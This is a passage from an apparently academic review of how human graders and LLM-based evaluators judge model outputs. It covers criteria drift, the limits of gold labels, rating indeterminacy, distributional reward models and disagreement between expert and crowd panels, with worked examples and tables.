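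Descriptions of consequences became more detailed in 54.8% of comparisons between rounds and less detailed in 32.3%. If the differences were only noise, gains and losses of detail should have been about equally common. The experts, who were psychologists and communication specialists, listed an average of 2.28 consequences per dialogue in the first round and 3.27 in the last. The other annotators' average barely changed, from 2.45 to 2.51. Average time per dialogue fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes. Fatigue could explain why the work got faster, but it is unlikely to explain why the descriptions became more detailed.

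Markiewicz and colleagues conclude that the annotators mostly refined their views rather than adopting fundamentally different ones. Some of the extra detail may come from reading a dialogue a second time. Experience also did little to improve agreement between annotators, as Krippendorff's alpha for the techniques they identified rose only from 0.319 to 0.327.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers to rate the quality of research ideas in their own fields from 0 to 10, in two waves a median of 23 days apart. Each wave contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same in both waves, and the researchers did not know that an idea would be repeated.

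The ICC between a researcher's two ratings of the repeated idea was 0.59, so the ratings were only moderately stable. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero. The researchers also rated each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity. The weight of these qualities in the overall ratings did not change significantly either.

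These results support the title's claim of drift less well than they support a claim of inconsistency. Some researchers may have become stricter and others more lenient, but ordinary noise would look the same with only two ratings. More waves would help. If a person's standard shifts by an independent random amount between waves, then

expected squared difference = 2σ² + kδ²

where σ² is the variance of occasion noise, δ² is the variance of the shift from one wave to the next, and k is the number of waves between the two ratings. Noise contributes the same amount however far apart the ratings are, while the contribution of drift grows. With two waves, k is always 1. The published figures imply a variance of about 5.0 for the changes in rating, and we can't tell how much of it is drift.

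Zhang, Wang and Chen also tuned an automated evaluator to the first-wave ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second wave. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the repeated idea had risen by 0.44 points, so they concluded that the tuning had brought no lasting gain. After correcting for that rise, the estimated gain was −0.16 points, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The interval includes both zero and the original 0.29-point gain, so it remains unclear whether the tuning helped.

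The two studies show that people judge the same material differently after a few weeks, and that experts may come to notice more. They don't show criteria drift, in which grading itself causes the change, because neither study had a comparison group that waited the same time without grading.

### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

Comparing criteria is a more direct test than comparing grades. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's services. Participants wrote criteria for three requests in their area, such as dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease. They then read three models' responses to each request and revised their criteria or added new ones. Five language models did the same.

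After seeing the responses, people and models wrote or revised roughly as many criteria as they had written before, but the content changed. The dietitians wrote no criteria about readability or visual formatting beforehand, but an average of 5.6 afterwards, more than a fifth of their new and revised criteria.

Some of the new criteria addressed faults in the responses. One dietitian thought a response had recommended unsuitable diets and added a criterion that ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling. Other new criteria asked for something a response had done well. One response began by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then required such verdicts to come "right away". The criteria of experts, lay people and models became more alike in this phase because all three groups were drawing on features of the same responses. Some differences remained.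 For example, one model's criteria called for an explanation of the glycaemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is genuine drift or closer to overfitting, in which criteria become too closely tailored to the outputs the grader has seen. For example, if all three responses use bullet points, a grader may start to require bullet points even though patients would be just as happy with a paragraph. They therefore recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs, and review outputs afterwards if resources allow.

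The study can't show whether seeing responses caused the criteria to change, because it had no group that spent the extra time thinking without seeing them. The researchers also asked participants to refine or add criteria, which made some changes likely. Falling counts are also hard to interpret. The dietitians' criteria about asking follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6, but the second figure covers only new or revised criteria, so it leaves out earlier ones that the dietitians were happy with and didn't rewrite.

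A better experiment would show two groups of graders different responses. If only the group that saw bullet points asked for them, the responses would be shaping the criteria. Researchers could then apply both groups' criteria to another model's outputs to see which criteria remained useful.

### The argument against fixing criteria in advance

Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22, in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Their argument has four steps:

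1. To grade outputs, a person needs criteria.
2. Some criteria emerge only through grading.
3. So nobody can fix the criteria completely before grading.
4. So a set of grades collected once is not a settled target for an automated evaluator.

Step 1 is true only in a weak sense. People can say whether they like an output without stating any criteria, as the two participants who graded first did. Even when graders have detailed criteria, those criteria don't always guide their grades. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators collapsed a long list of criteria into a few overall impressions, and gave different explanations when their scores were unanimous. People need stated criteria when they have to pass a standard on to a colleague or a program. A developer can therefore escape the catch-22 by starting with rough overall grades and writing the criteria afterwards.

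There is more evidence for step 2. *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight practitioners while they set up an evaluation of news headlines. One had trouble defining criteria before seeing any headlines, and participants expected to need several rounds of revision. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) examined 20 definitions that professional content moderators had written for categories of images. The moderators typically drafted a definition and then searched for borderline images, which exposed gaps in the wording. Scores may require more comparison than pass-or-fail grades. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) argues that a person must compare outputs across score levels to find out which criteria separate the levels.

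The evidence supports the claim that individuals working alone will usually miss some criteria that they would accept as soon as they saw the right example. It does not show that people can discover these criteria only by grading outputs. The dietitians did not mention formatting until they had read some responses, but lay people in the same study wrote an average of 1.8 criteria about it beforehand. Some people may therefore foresee criteria that others learn from outputs, and even those others may need only to read the outputs, not grade them. Developers could reduce the problem by asking several kinds of people for criteria at the start.

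Step 3 follows from this modest claim, but the word "completely" is important. EvalGen's participants typically removed some of the suggested criteria and added one or two of their own, rather than starting over. Some criteria, such as a hospital's rule about mentioning emergency services, can stay the same whatever the outputs look like.

The argument's practical importance comes from step 4 and depends on what the developer stored. If the dataset contains only a thumbs up or down for each output, changing the criterion from "all" to "most" makes an unknown number of grades obsolete. If it records how many entities were proper nouns, the developer can recalculate every grade in seconds. New criteria take more work because someone has to look at the old outputs again.

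Drift during a single session can also leave a dataset with one standard for the early outputs and another for the late ones. An evaluator fitted to those grades would learn a mixture that the grader never held at any one time. To check for this, the grader could regrade the first 20 or so outputs at the end, without seeing the original grades. If the new grades are mostly stricter or mostly more lenient, the earlier ones need revising. If the changes go both ways about equally often, noise is a more likely explanation, although drift on several criteria could also produce that pattern.

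### Whether criteria settle

EvalGen's participants were new to the task, and their criteria might have stopped changing with more practice. Shankar and colleagues reply that the participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour, so new behaviour could always prompt further changes. They compare graders to courts, which never fully settle their criteria because new cases keep arriving, and to teachers, who often update a grading rubric to reflect common errors.

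This reply is convincing about new models but less so about a fixed one. Suppose a fault appears in 5% of a model's outputs and a grader adds a criterion on first seeing it. The chance of not seeing the fault in ten outputs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a participant who stopped after ten grades would probably not have seen it. After 60 outputs, that chance is below 5%. New criteria should therefore become rarer as grading continues, until only unusual faults are left to find. A fault that appears in 1% of outputs still has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 100. When the developer switches to another model, the mix of faults changes and the process partly starts again.

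This calculation covers added criteria but not reinterpreted ones. A grader who has relaxed "all" to "most" could become strict again after a run of excellent outputs. No study described here followed graders long enough to show whether such changes eventually stop.

Revising a rubric can make it worse. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), language models freely revised a rubric for checking reports. The original rubric passed 97.2% of correct reports. After the model Opus revised it, it passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another, largely because Opus kept adding requirements that a report recommend remedies. A person revising a rubric could also become attached to a requirement that the task never included. As a safeguard, Szymanski and colleagues cite long-standing advice that teachers write the rubric before they read any student work. Teachers can still update the rubric later, as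 long as they have a reason for each change and apply it to the essays already marked.

How far criteria can settle also depends on whether graders discover standards they already held or make them up as they go. Psychologists who study constructed preferences argue that people often work out what they prefer only when someone asks, and that the way of asking affects the answer. In the best-known evidence, many people choose a gamble with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but put a higher price on the second. Szymanski and colleagues offer belief updating as a related explanation for their own results, meaning that people who see the same new evidence revise their standards in the same direction.

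An experiment could test whether graders discover criteria they already held or construct them while grading. Two groups would grade the same outputs in different orders. If graders are discovering their criteria, the order should matter less and less, and both groups should end up with similar criteria. If the outputs they see first have a lasting influence, the groups could end up with different criteria and grade the same output differently, even though everyone had seen the same outputs and graded carefully.

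## Whether an output has one correct grade

When two careful people grade the same output differently, an automated evaluator can't match both. Checking the evaluator against a gold label makes sense if the output has one correct grade and the label estimates that grade well. Critics of gold labels doubt one or both of these conditions.

### The argument for gold labels

The reasoning behind gold labels has four steps:

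1. Each output has one correct grade.
2. Each grader reports that grade with some error. The errors are independent, and each grader is right more often than wrong.
3. So the majority's grade is more likely to be correct in a larger panel.
4. So an evaluator's agreement with the majority measures its accuracy.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 by Condorcet's jury theorem. If each grader gives the correct pass or fail grade 70% of the time, a majority of three is correct 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of 25 about 98%.

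The gain from adding graders depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. Suppose a medical answer contains a plausible false claim that 80% of graders believe. A single grader would be right 20% of the time, but a majority of five would be right only about 6% of the time, and adding more graders would make the wrong label even more likely.

The argument is convincing for questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a summary gets a date wrong. The dispute is about overall quality and criteria that require judgment.

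### What the critics reject

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, reject step 1. They had people label the relation between two terms in sentences from medical texts. One sentence reported signs of a fibrosis in patients with kidney failure who had received gadolinium agents. Some annotators labelled the fibrosis a side effect, and others said the agents caused it. Both readings seem reasonable, and most experts could not tell the two relations apart in this sentence. Aroyo and Welty conclude that the correct label is a matter of opinion.

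They also reject the assumption in step 2 that disagreement is error. One of their example sentences says that when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT helped control the insects that spread typhus. Annotators disagreed about whether this sentence expresses a relation between antibiotics and typhus, but they agreed about another sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. The disagreement showed which sentence was unclear, and a majority vote would have discarded that information.

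A comparison of medical experts with lay annotators also gives a reason to doubt that graders make mistakes independently. One sentence said that a physician had identified "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts labelled the relationship as causal because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease, while the lay annotators read the sentence more literally and marked no relation. People with the same training can share a mistake, and adding more of them to a panel would not remove it.

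Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their examples don't support that. The gadolinium sentence shows that two labels overlap, and the DDT sentence shows that a text can suggest something without stating it. Someone who believes in a single truth could accept both points. Their own method marks workers as low quality if they consistently disagree with the crowd and generally agree with no other worker, which makes sense only if some readings are wrong.

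Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues more modestly that the usual practice assumes a ground truth and so neglects genuine variation, which can come from disagreement, subjectivity or several plausible answers. This argument requires step 1 to fail only for some outputs. That still undermines step 4, because a developer who can't identify those outputs doesn't know which departures from the majority are mistakes.

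A separate objection to step 3 comes from *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), which argues that panels are often too small to capture the range of opinion, and that majority voting enforces a consensus even when they are large enough. Under majority voting, a 60–40 split produces the same label as a unanimous vote.

### Fixing the user and the purpose

Defenders of gold labels can reply that a better question would have one correct answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two faults in instructions. An instruction is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to tell what the speaker means, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". A developer can address both. For the question about coffee, the instructions could state that the user has high blood pressure and define a helpful answer as one that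 gives a safe number of cups a day. If two graders still disagreed, one of them would probably be wrong about the medical facts or about what the answer said.

Having the developer specify the grading standard works better for narrow criteria than for overall quality, which also depends on how much the user wants to read. The developer could specify that too, but the grade would then be correct only for one imagined user.

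Precise instructions can also lead annotators to agree on a bad label. Aroyo and Welty describe official guidelines that required annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the chaos in the capital counted as placing her in the capital. Annotators who followed the rule would have agreed on that label, even though many of them would have thought it false.

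Another way to get a single correct answer is to ask about the users as a group. "Would most of our users find this helpful?" has one correct answer even if users' tastes differ. A majority vote is a natural way to estimate it if the panel resembles the users. But the label then describes only majority opinion, so an evaluator that matches it is good at predicting that opinion, and a grader in the minority has not made a mistake.

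The other main reply is that some decisions need a single grade, as when a filter has to show an answer or block it. This is true, but the developer can collect individual grades first and choose later how to turn them into a decision. Suppose 35% of graders find a joke offensive. A children's app might block anything that at least 20% find offensive, while a forum for adults might set the limit at 60%. Both could use the same individual grades, but if the developer had kept only the majority label, "not offensive", the children's app would show the joke.

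### Forced choices and response sets

Even when an evaluation keeps every grade, the grades can misrepresent what people think. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study outputs for which more than one grade is reasonable, which they later named rating indeterminacy. Most evaluations use a forced choice, in which graders must pick one grade. The alternative is to ask each grader for a response set, which includes every grade they consider reasonable.

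Suppose graders decide whether an answer is helpful:

| Grades the grader would accept | Share of graders | Say "yes" when forced | Say "no" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Only "no" | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Either | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 60% | 40% |

When graders have to choose, "yes" beats "no" by 60 to 40, although 70% of them find each answer acceptable. The whole lead comes from the 40% who would accept either answer. Three quarters of them choose "yes", perhaps because they like to give the benefit of the doubt. If three quarters of them chose "no" instead, "no" would win by 60 to 40, with no change in what graders find acceptable.

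A larger panel would not fix this, because the lead does not come from random error. The vote also does not show how many graders would have accepted either answer. The split would still be 60–40 if 60% of graders accepted only "yes" and 40% only "no", or if all of them accepted either answer and 60% happened to say "yes". "No" is acceptable to 40% of graders in the first case and to all of them in the second.

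### The error and forced-choice matrices

Guerdan and colleagues model a grade as the result of two steps. Each grader starts with a stable response set, which contains the grades that the person would consistently accept when working carefully. A lapse of attention can turn this into a different observed response set. A forced choice then reduces the observed set to one grade. For output i, the model is

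O<sub>i</sub> = F<sub>i</sub>(E<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>i</sub>*)

Here θ<sub>i</sub>* lists the share of graders with each stable response set. The error matrix E<sub>i</sub> gives the probability of each observed set for every stable one, and the forced-choice matrix F<sub>i</sub> gives the probability of each single grade for every observed set. The result, O<sub>i</sub>, is the share of votes for each grade. If nobody makes an error in the example,

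share of "yes" votes = (1 × 0.30) + (0 × 0.30) + (0.75 × 0.40) = 0.60

Now suppose that a quarter of the flexible graders overlook the case for "no" and would record only "yes". The observed sets become 40% only "yes", 30% only "no" and 30% either, and the vote moves to 62.5–37.5 for "yes". Someone who saw only the vote couldn't tell how much of the lead came from carelessness and how much from how people broke ties.

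The decomposition theorem proves that this formula holds under the model's assumptions, and that it has a reverse:

θ<sub>i</sub>* = E′<sub>i</sub>(F′<sub>i</sub>O<sub>i</sub>)

The reverse matrices contain the opposite probabilities, such as the chance that someone who said "no" would also accept "yes". In the original example, 40 of every 100 people said "no", and 10 of those 40 would also accept "yes", so this chance is 25%. A developer who knew that figure could add a quarter of the 40% who said "no" to the 60% who said "yes", and find that 70% of people consider "yes" acceptable.

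The 25% figure can't be calculated from the votes alone. A second theorem shows that, even when graders make no errors, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that it has a separate option for every possible response set. A yes-or-no question would be fully specified if it had a third option for "both answers are reasonable". Labelling that option "maybe" without an explanation would be risky, because some graders would use it to mean "I can't tell".

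The model assumes that graders with the same response set for an output have the same probability of making each error and of breaking a tie in each direction. The decomposition follows from these assumptions by ordinary probability theory, so proving it is no evidence that people grade this way. The assumption about ties seems particularly doubtful when grading safety. A parent and a comedian might both find a joke borderline, but the parent may be more likely to call it offensive when forced to choose.

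### How validation can pick the wrong evaluator

People and language models may break ties differently, which can mislead a developer who compares evaluators. Imagine running two evaluators many times on the answer from the example:

| | Forced "yes" votes | "Yes" acceptable | "No" acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Evaluator A | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Evaluator B | 60% | 60% | 40% |

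Evaluator A accepts the same answers as people but usually chooses "no" when it accepts both. Evaluator B never accepts both answers, but its forced choices happen to match people's, so a comparison of forced choices would favour B. Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the acceptability figures instead, by summing the squared differences between the evaluator's and people's. The sum is zero for A and 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10 for B. They also prove that two measures of agreement can rank evaluators in opposite orders unless one measure always rises with the other.

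In the first version of their experiment, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues had five commercial language models grade toxicity in Civil Comments, a public dataset. The evaluator chosen by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen with response sets. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), covers 11 grading tasks and nine commercial models, and reports a largest loss of 31%. These are the worst cases. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same evaluator ranked first both by Cohen's kappa and by performance in use.

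"Performance" here depends on what the evaluator is used for. In content filtering, it is how often the evaluator and people make the same decision about whether to allow or suppress an output. In prevalence estimation, it is how closely the evaluator's estimate of the share of outputs with some property, such as toxicity, matches people's estimate. For the fluency of SummEval summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one standard measure of agreement on forced choices, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have increased the bias by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1.

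These results show that the problem could be large, but not how large it is in practice, because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, not their response sets. Guerdan and colleagues therefore tried a range of values for the chance that someone who gave the negative grade would also accept the positive one. They took the range from the language models, which had answered in both formats. For SummEval fluency, the range was 0.10 to 0.53. People may be more or less flexible than the models.

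Some of the loss also comes from a change of format. In the SummEval example, the researchers assumed that people accept only the grade they gave, but the ranking of evaluators was still wrong because they were compared on forced choices and then used with response sets. A developer who used the same format both times would avoid that part of the loss.

The remedy may take little extra grading. With only 100 outputs graded in both formats, Guerdan and colleagues could estimate the missing probabilities well enough to choose evaluators almost as successfully as with complete information. If a developer has only forced choices, comparing the full distribution of votes works better than comparing majority labels. Guerdan and colleagues recommend Kullback–Leibler divergence for this in their paper, but on their code page they recommend a related measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also suggest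 on the code page checking whether the ranking of evaluators holds under different assumptions about people's flexibility, which seems safer than relying on either measure.

### Reward models on contested pairs

Majority labels also affect how developers train models. A reward model gives each response a score, and developers use these scores to train a chatbot to write responses that people prefer. The common Bradley–Terry design converts the scores of two responses, r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub>, into a predicted preference:

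P(a grader prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

If the training data contain only majority labels, a pair of responses that split graders three to one looks the same as a pair on which they were unanimous. Training on every grade preserves that difference. Even then, equal scores for two responses could mean that all graders are indifferent, or that half strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other.

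Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The models predicted about as strong a preference on contested pairs as on pairs where graders agreed, even when trained on every grade. They also predicted fairly strong preferences on ties. On MultiPref pairs that most graders called a tie, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher a 66% chance of being preferred, compared with 79% on pairs with high agreement.

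A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response. One design predicts a mean and a variance. It treats a difference of less than 0.5 between two scores as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 as a significant preference. Suppose two responses have the same mean and their scores vary independently. If each has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 76% of graders will call a tie. If each has a standard deviation of 1.5, it predicts that only 19% will call a tie and that 24% will significantly prefer each response. A Bradley–Terry model would predict a 50% chance of either response being preferred in both cases.

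Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each design identified strongly contested pairs, where at least one grader significantly preferred the first response and at least one significantly preferred the second. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a contested pair as more divisive than an agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy is how often the model favoured the same response as a grader.

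| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every grade | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | | | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 on both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Accuracy did not fall on MultiPref, but it fell by about two percentage points on HelpSteer2.

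An AUROC of 0.648 is still low for a tool that has to find contested pairs. About 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs are strongly contested. If the model's divisiveness scores follow normal curves with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the other pairs would catch only about 23% of the strongly contested ones. Roughly seven in ten flagged pairs would then not be strongly contested.

Prompted language models also tend to pick winners, even when graders disagree. On MultiPref, an evaluator named a winner in 76.0% of strongly contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal evaluator would call contested pairs ties. That is debatable, because if 70% of users prefer one response, a developer who can offer only one has a good reason to count it as the winner. A tie would also hide whether people were divided or indifferent.

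Their evidence about refusals is more troubling. The evaluator was tested on pairs of responses to requests from a dataset about harmful behaviour, where one response complied and the other refused. When graders were divided, it favoured the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who had deliberately chosen the more cautious policy would lose points for it, however well the model carried it out.

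### What to collect instead of a gold label

The alternatives to a gold label differ in cost and suit different decisions:

| Alternative | What the developer has to collect | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of grades | One grade each from many graders | Estimating how many users an output would displease |
| Set of acceptable grades | Every reasonable grade from each of several graders | Checking whether an evaluator's grade is defensible |
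| Separate label for each group | A panel from every group | Finding outputs that suit one group and harm another |
| Abstention | Enough grades to detect disagreement, plus a review of the withheld outputs | Automating only the clear cases |

Estimating the distribution of grades for an output takes many graders. Aroyo and Welty found that the distribution of labels stopped changing much at 15 to 20 people per sentence. However, their published chart pools 30 sentences, and the distribution for a single output is harder to estimate. If 16 people split evenly, the 95% margin of error is about 25 percentage points, so a developer could not distinguish an evenly divided public from one that leans 65–35. Smaller panels can still give a good average over a whole dataset.

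A language model can supply a distribution of grades with little extra computation, because it assigns a probability to every possible grade. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean of this distribution consistently worked better than the single most likely grade. Suppose an evaluator gives each of two outputs a 45% chance of a 4 and a 15% chance of a 2, with the remaining 40% on a 5 for the first output and on a 3 for the second. The most likely grade is 4 for both, but the means are 4.1 and 3.3. These probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty, so a developer would have to compare them with people's grades before using them to predict how much people will disagree.

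Response sets collect more information from each grader, but it is unclear how much longer they take. On their code page, Guerdan and colleagues suggest that they may be easier for yes-or-no questions, since graders needn't decide close calls, and slower when there are many options. They also claim that response sets still rank evaluators reliably when graders fill them in hastily. The proof behind that claim has a condition, which the simulated evaluators met because their errors were unrelated to the graders'. Suppose 50% of careful graders would accept "toxic" for a comment, but only 40% of hasty graders do because they miss some insults. An evaluator whose figure is 42% would then look better than one whose figure is 52%, although the second is closer to the careful graders.

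Separate labels for each of four groups, with five graders per group, require 20 grades per output, and five graders are still too few to show that two groups differ on any one output. Separate labels are most useful when the developer can act on the difference, for example by giving beginners and specialists different answers.

Zhang and colleagues recommend abstention for general benchmarks, which they think should include only cases where graders largely agree. They used a distributional reward model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 that it rated most divisive. In 21 of these, some responses complied and others refused, and WildBench's evaluator preferred the complying response every time. In eight, the request was underspecified. A model asked the user for clarification in six of those eight cases and lost in five.

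Without these prompts, the benchmark would no longer penalise a cautious model, but it would also fail to detect a model that refuses far too often. A developer could instead grade responses to them separately, for compliance with a written policy on refusals and clarifying questions, which would make a gold label much easier to defend.

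## Whose grades the evaluator is compared with

A developer who keeps every grade still has to choose the graders, and the same automated evaluator can look good or useless depending on that choice. Reliability alone isn't enough reason to choose a panel. A panel that grades medical answers by how reassuring they sound can be as reliable as one that grades them by accuracy, but a developer can't use its grades to check whether the answers are accurate.

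### Two panels, the same summaries

SummEval offers a rare comparison of expert and crowdworker grades, because both panels graded the same 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems had written for 100 news articles. The three experts had each written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in a thesis. Five crowdworkers, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, also graded each summary. Fabbri and colleagues gave both panels the same instructions and accepted only crowdworkers with at least 10,000 approved tasks, but the correlation between the two panels' average grades was still close to zero.

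In November 2026, Narayanan tested six sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, as automated evaluators. Each model scored every summary, and Narayanan correlated its scores with each panel's average. The table shows the results for the largest model, along with two comparisons between people.

| Quality | Evaluator and experts | Evaluator and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
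|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The experts predicted the crowd's grades no better than the evaluator did, so a weak evaluator can't explain the gap. From the smallest model to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, with a dip at 3 billion parameters, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

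The last column shows that the crowdworkers were not grading at random either. If another five similar crowdworkers had graded the same summaries, their averages should have correlated at about 0.83 with the original averages. The corresponding figure for the experts ranged from 0.71 for relevance to 0.96 for consistency, so a developer who checked only reliability would have accepted either panel.

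Fabbri and colleagues suspected that a crowdworker's overall impression of a summary influenced all four of its grades. If so, the crowd's overall grades should at least resemble the experts' overall grades, but Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two. Summary length didn't explain the crowd's grades either.

### What the crowd's grades tracked

Narayanan then measured how much of the variation in grades depended on which system wrote the summary, and how much on which article it summarised:

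η² = variation between group averages / total variation

Even random grades produce a small η², because group averages differ slightly by chance. With 1,600 summaries, the expected η² from random grades is 15/1,599 (0.009) when the summaries are grouped by 16 systems, and 99/1,599 (0.062) when they are grouped by 100 articles.

| Source of grades | Share explained by system | Share explained by article |
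|---|---|---|
| Random grades | 0.009 | 0.062 |
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Crowd | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |
| Largest evaluator | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |

The experts' grades clearly separated the systems, but the crowd's grades separated them no better than random numbers would. The benchmark is meant for choosing among these systems, and an evaluator that perfectly reproduced the crowd's grades would be useless for that.

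The source article explains only 5 to 9 percentage points more of the variation in the crowd's grades than chance would, so Narayanan overstates its role in saying that the grades vary mainly by article. Given the crowd's reliability, roughly three-quarters of the variation in its average grades reflects something the crowdworkers agreed on that neither the system nor the article explains. It has to come from the individual summaries, but nobody has identified what it is.

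One possibility is that the crowd grades were attached to the wrong summaries. If all five grades for each summary had been moved together to a different summary of the same article, the crowdworkers would still agree with one another and grades would still differ between articles, but the differences between systems would vanish, along with most of the correlation with the experts, as in the table. There is no direct evidence of such a mix-up, but Narayanan's checks covered the number of records and the agreement within each panel, and would not have caught one. Having new crowdworkers grade a few hundred of the summaries would settle the question.

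Even if the data are sound, the cause of the gap is unclear. Only the experts had a second round of grading, so the panels differed in procedure as well as in people. Narayanan therefore draws no conclusion about the crowdworkers' skill or about which panel was right.

The study also used one dataset and one family of models. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence from other models. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored the same summaries, and both agreed more with the experts than with the crowd on everything except fluency, where their alpha with the experts was negative. The rubric penalised capitalisation errors and every summary was in lower case, so the models may have marked them all down for something the experts ignored.

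Other suitable datasets will be harder to find. Narayanan audited 13 resources for validating evaluators, and only SummEval allowed the full test on individual outputs. Most of the others don't have two identifiable panels grading the same outputs, so a similar gap in them would go unnoticed.

### A precedent in machine translation

Machine translation researchers had met the same problem five years earlier. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), professional translators regraded the leading entries in a 2020 translation competition, along with human translations. They marked every error, with a five-point penalty for most major errors and a one-point penalty for most minor ones. For Chinese to English, their ranking correlated negatively with the competition's official ranking, which came from crowdworkers.

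The official graders had also used a different method, comparing each output with a reference translation. To better isolate the effect of who was grading, Freitag and colleagues asked new groups of crowdworkers and professionals to use the same scale from 0 to 6. The professionals ranked the two human translations first and second out of ten, while the crowdworkers ranked them second and seventh. The crowdworkers' average scores for the ten ranged only from 4.83 to 5.11, compared with 3.89 to 4.34 for the professionals. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each passage received three professional grades but only one from the crowd.

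Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers favour literal translations because they are easy to check. The translation systems in the study are long out of date, but the problem may well be worse with better ones, because untrained readers find a subtle change of meaning in a fluent sentence much harder to spot than a garbled sentence.

### Trained and general readers

Recent comparisons show that experts and lay people can differ in what they want, as well as in how well they spot errors. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 graduates of creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to choose between excerpts by AI models and by trained writers. Each excerpt imitated a well-known author, and neither group knew which were AI-generated. The first two rows below are calculated from the published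 odds ratios for writing quality, and the last two use the study's own estimates.

| AI excerpt | Readers | Chose the AI excerpt | Kappa within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | Trained writers | 27% | 0.41 |
| Prompted model | General readers | 57% | 0.08 |
| Model fine-tuned on the author's books | Trained writers | 58% | 0.67 |
| Model fine-tuned on the author's books | General readers | 70% | 0.12 |

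The two groups reached opposite verdicts on excerpts from prompted models. An evaluator that matched the trained writers would have steered a publisher away from text that most of its customers preferred. The trained writers had also written the human excerpts, though none of them judged their own. Both groups preferred the AI excerpts after fine-tuning, so the disagreement depended on the particular outputs rather than on a fixed difference between the groups.

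The general readers' kappa was 0.08, so knowing one reader's choice barely helps predict another's choice on the same pair. Their overall preference for AI is still well established, because hundreds of readers made thousands of choices. A developer could use these data to tell which source general readers prefer on average, but not which of two particular excerpts they would prefer, unless many people had judged that pair.

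### Age, community and country

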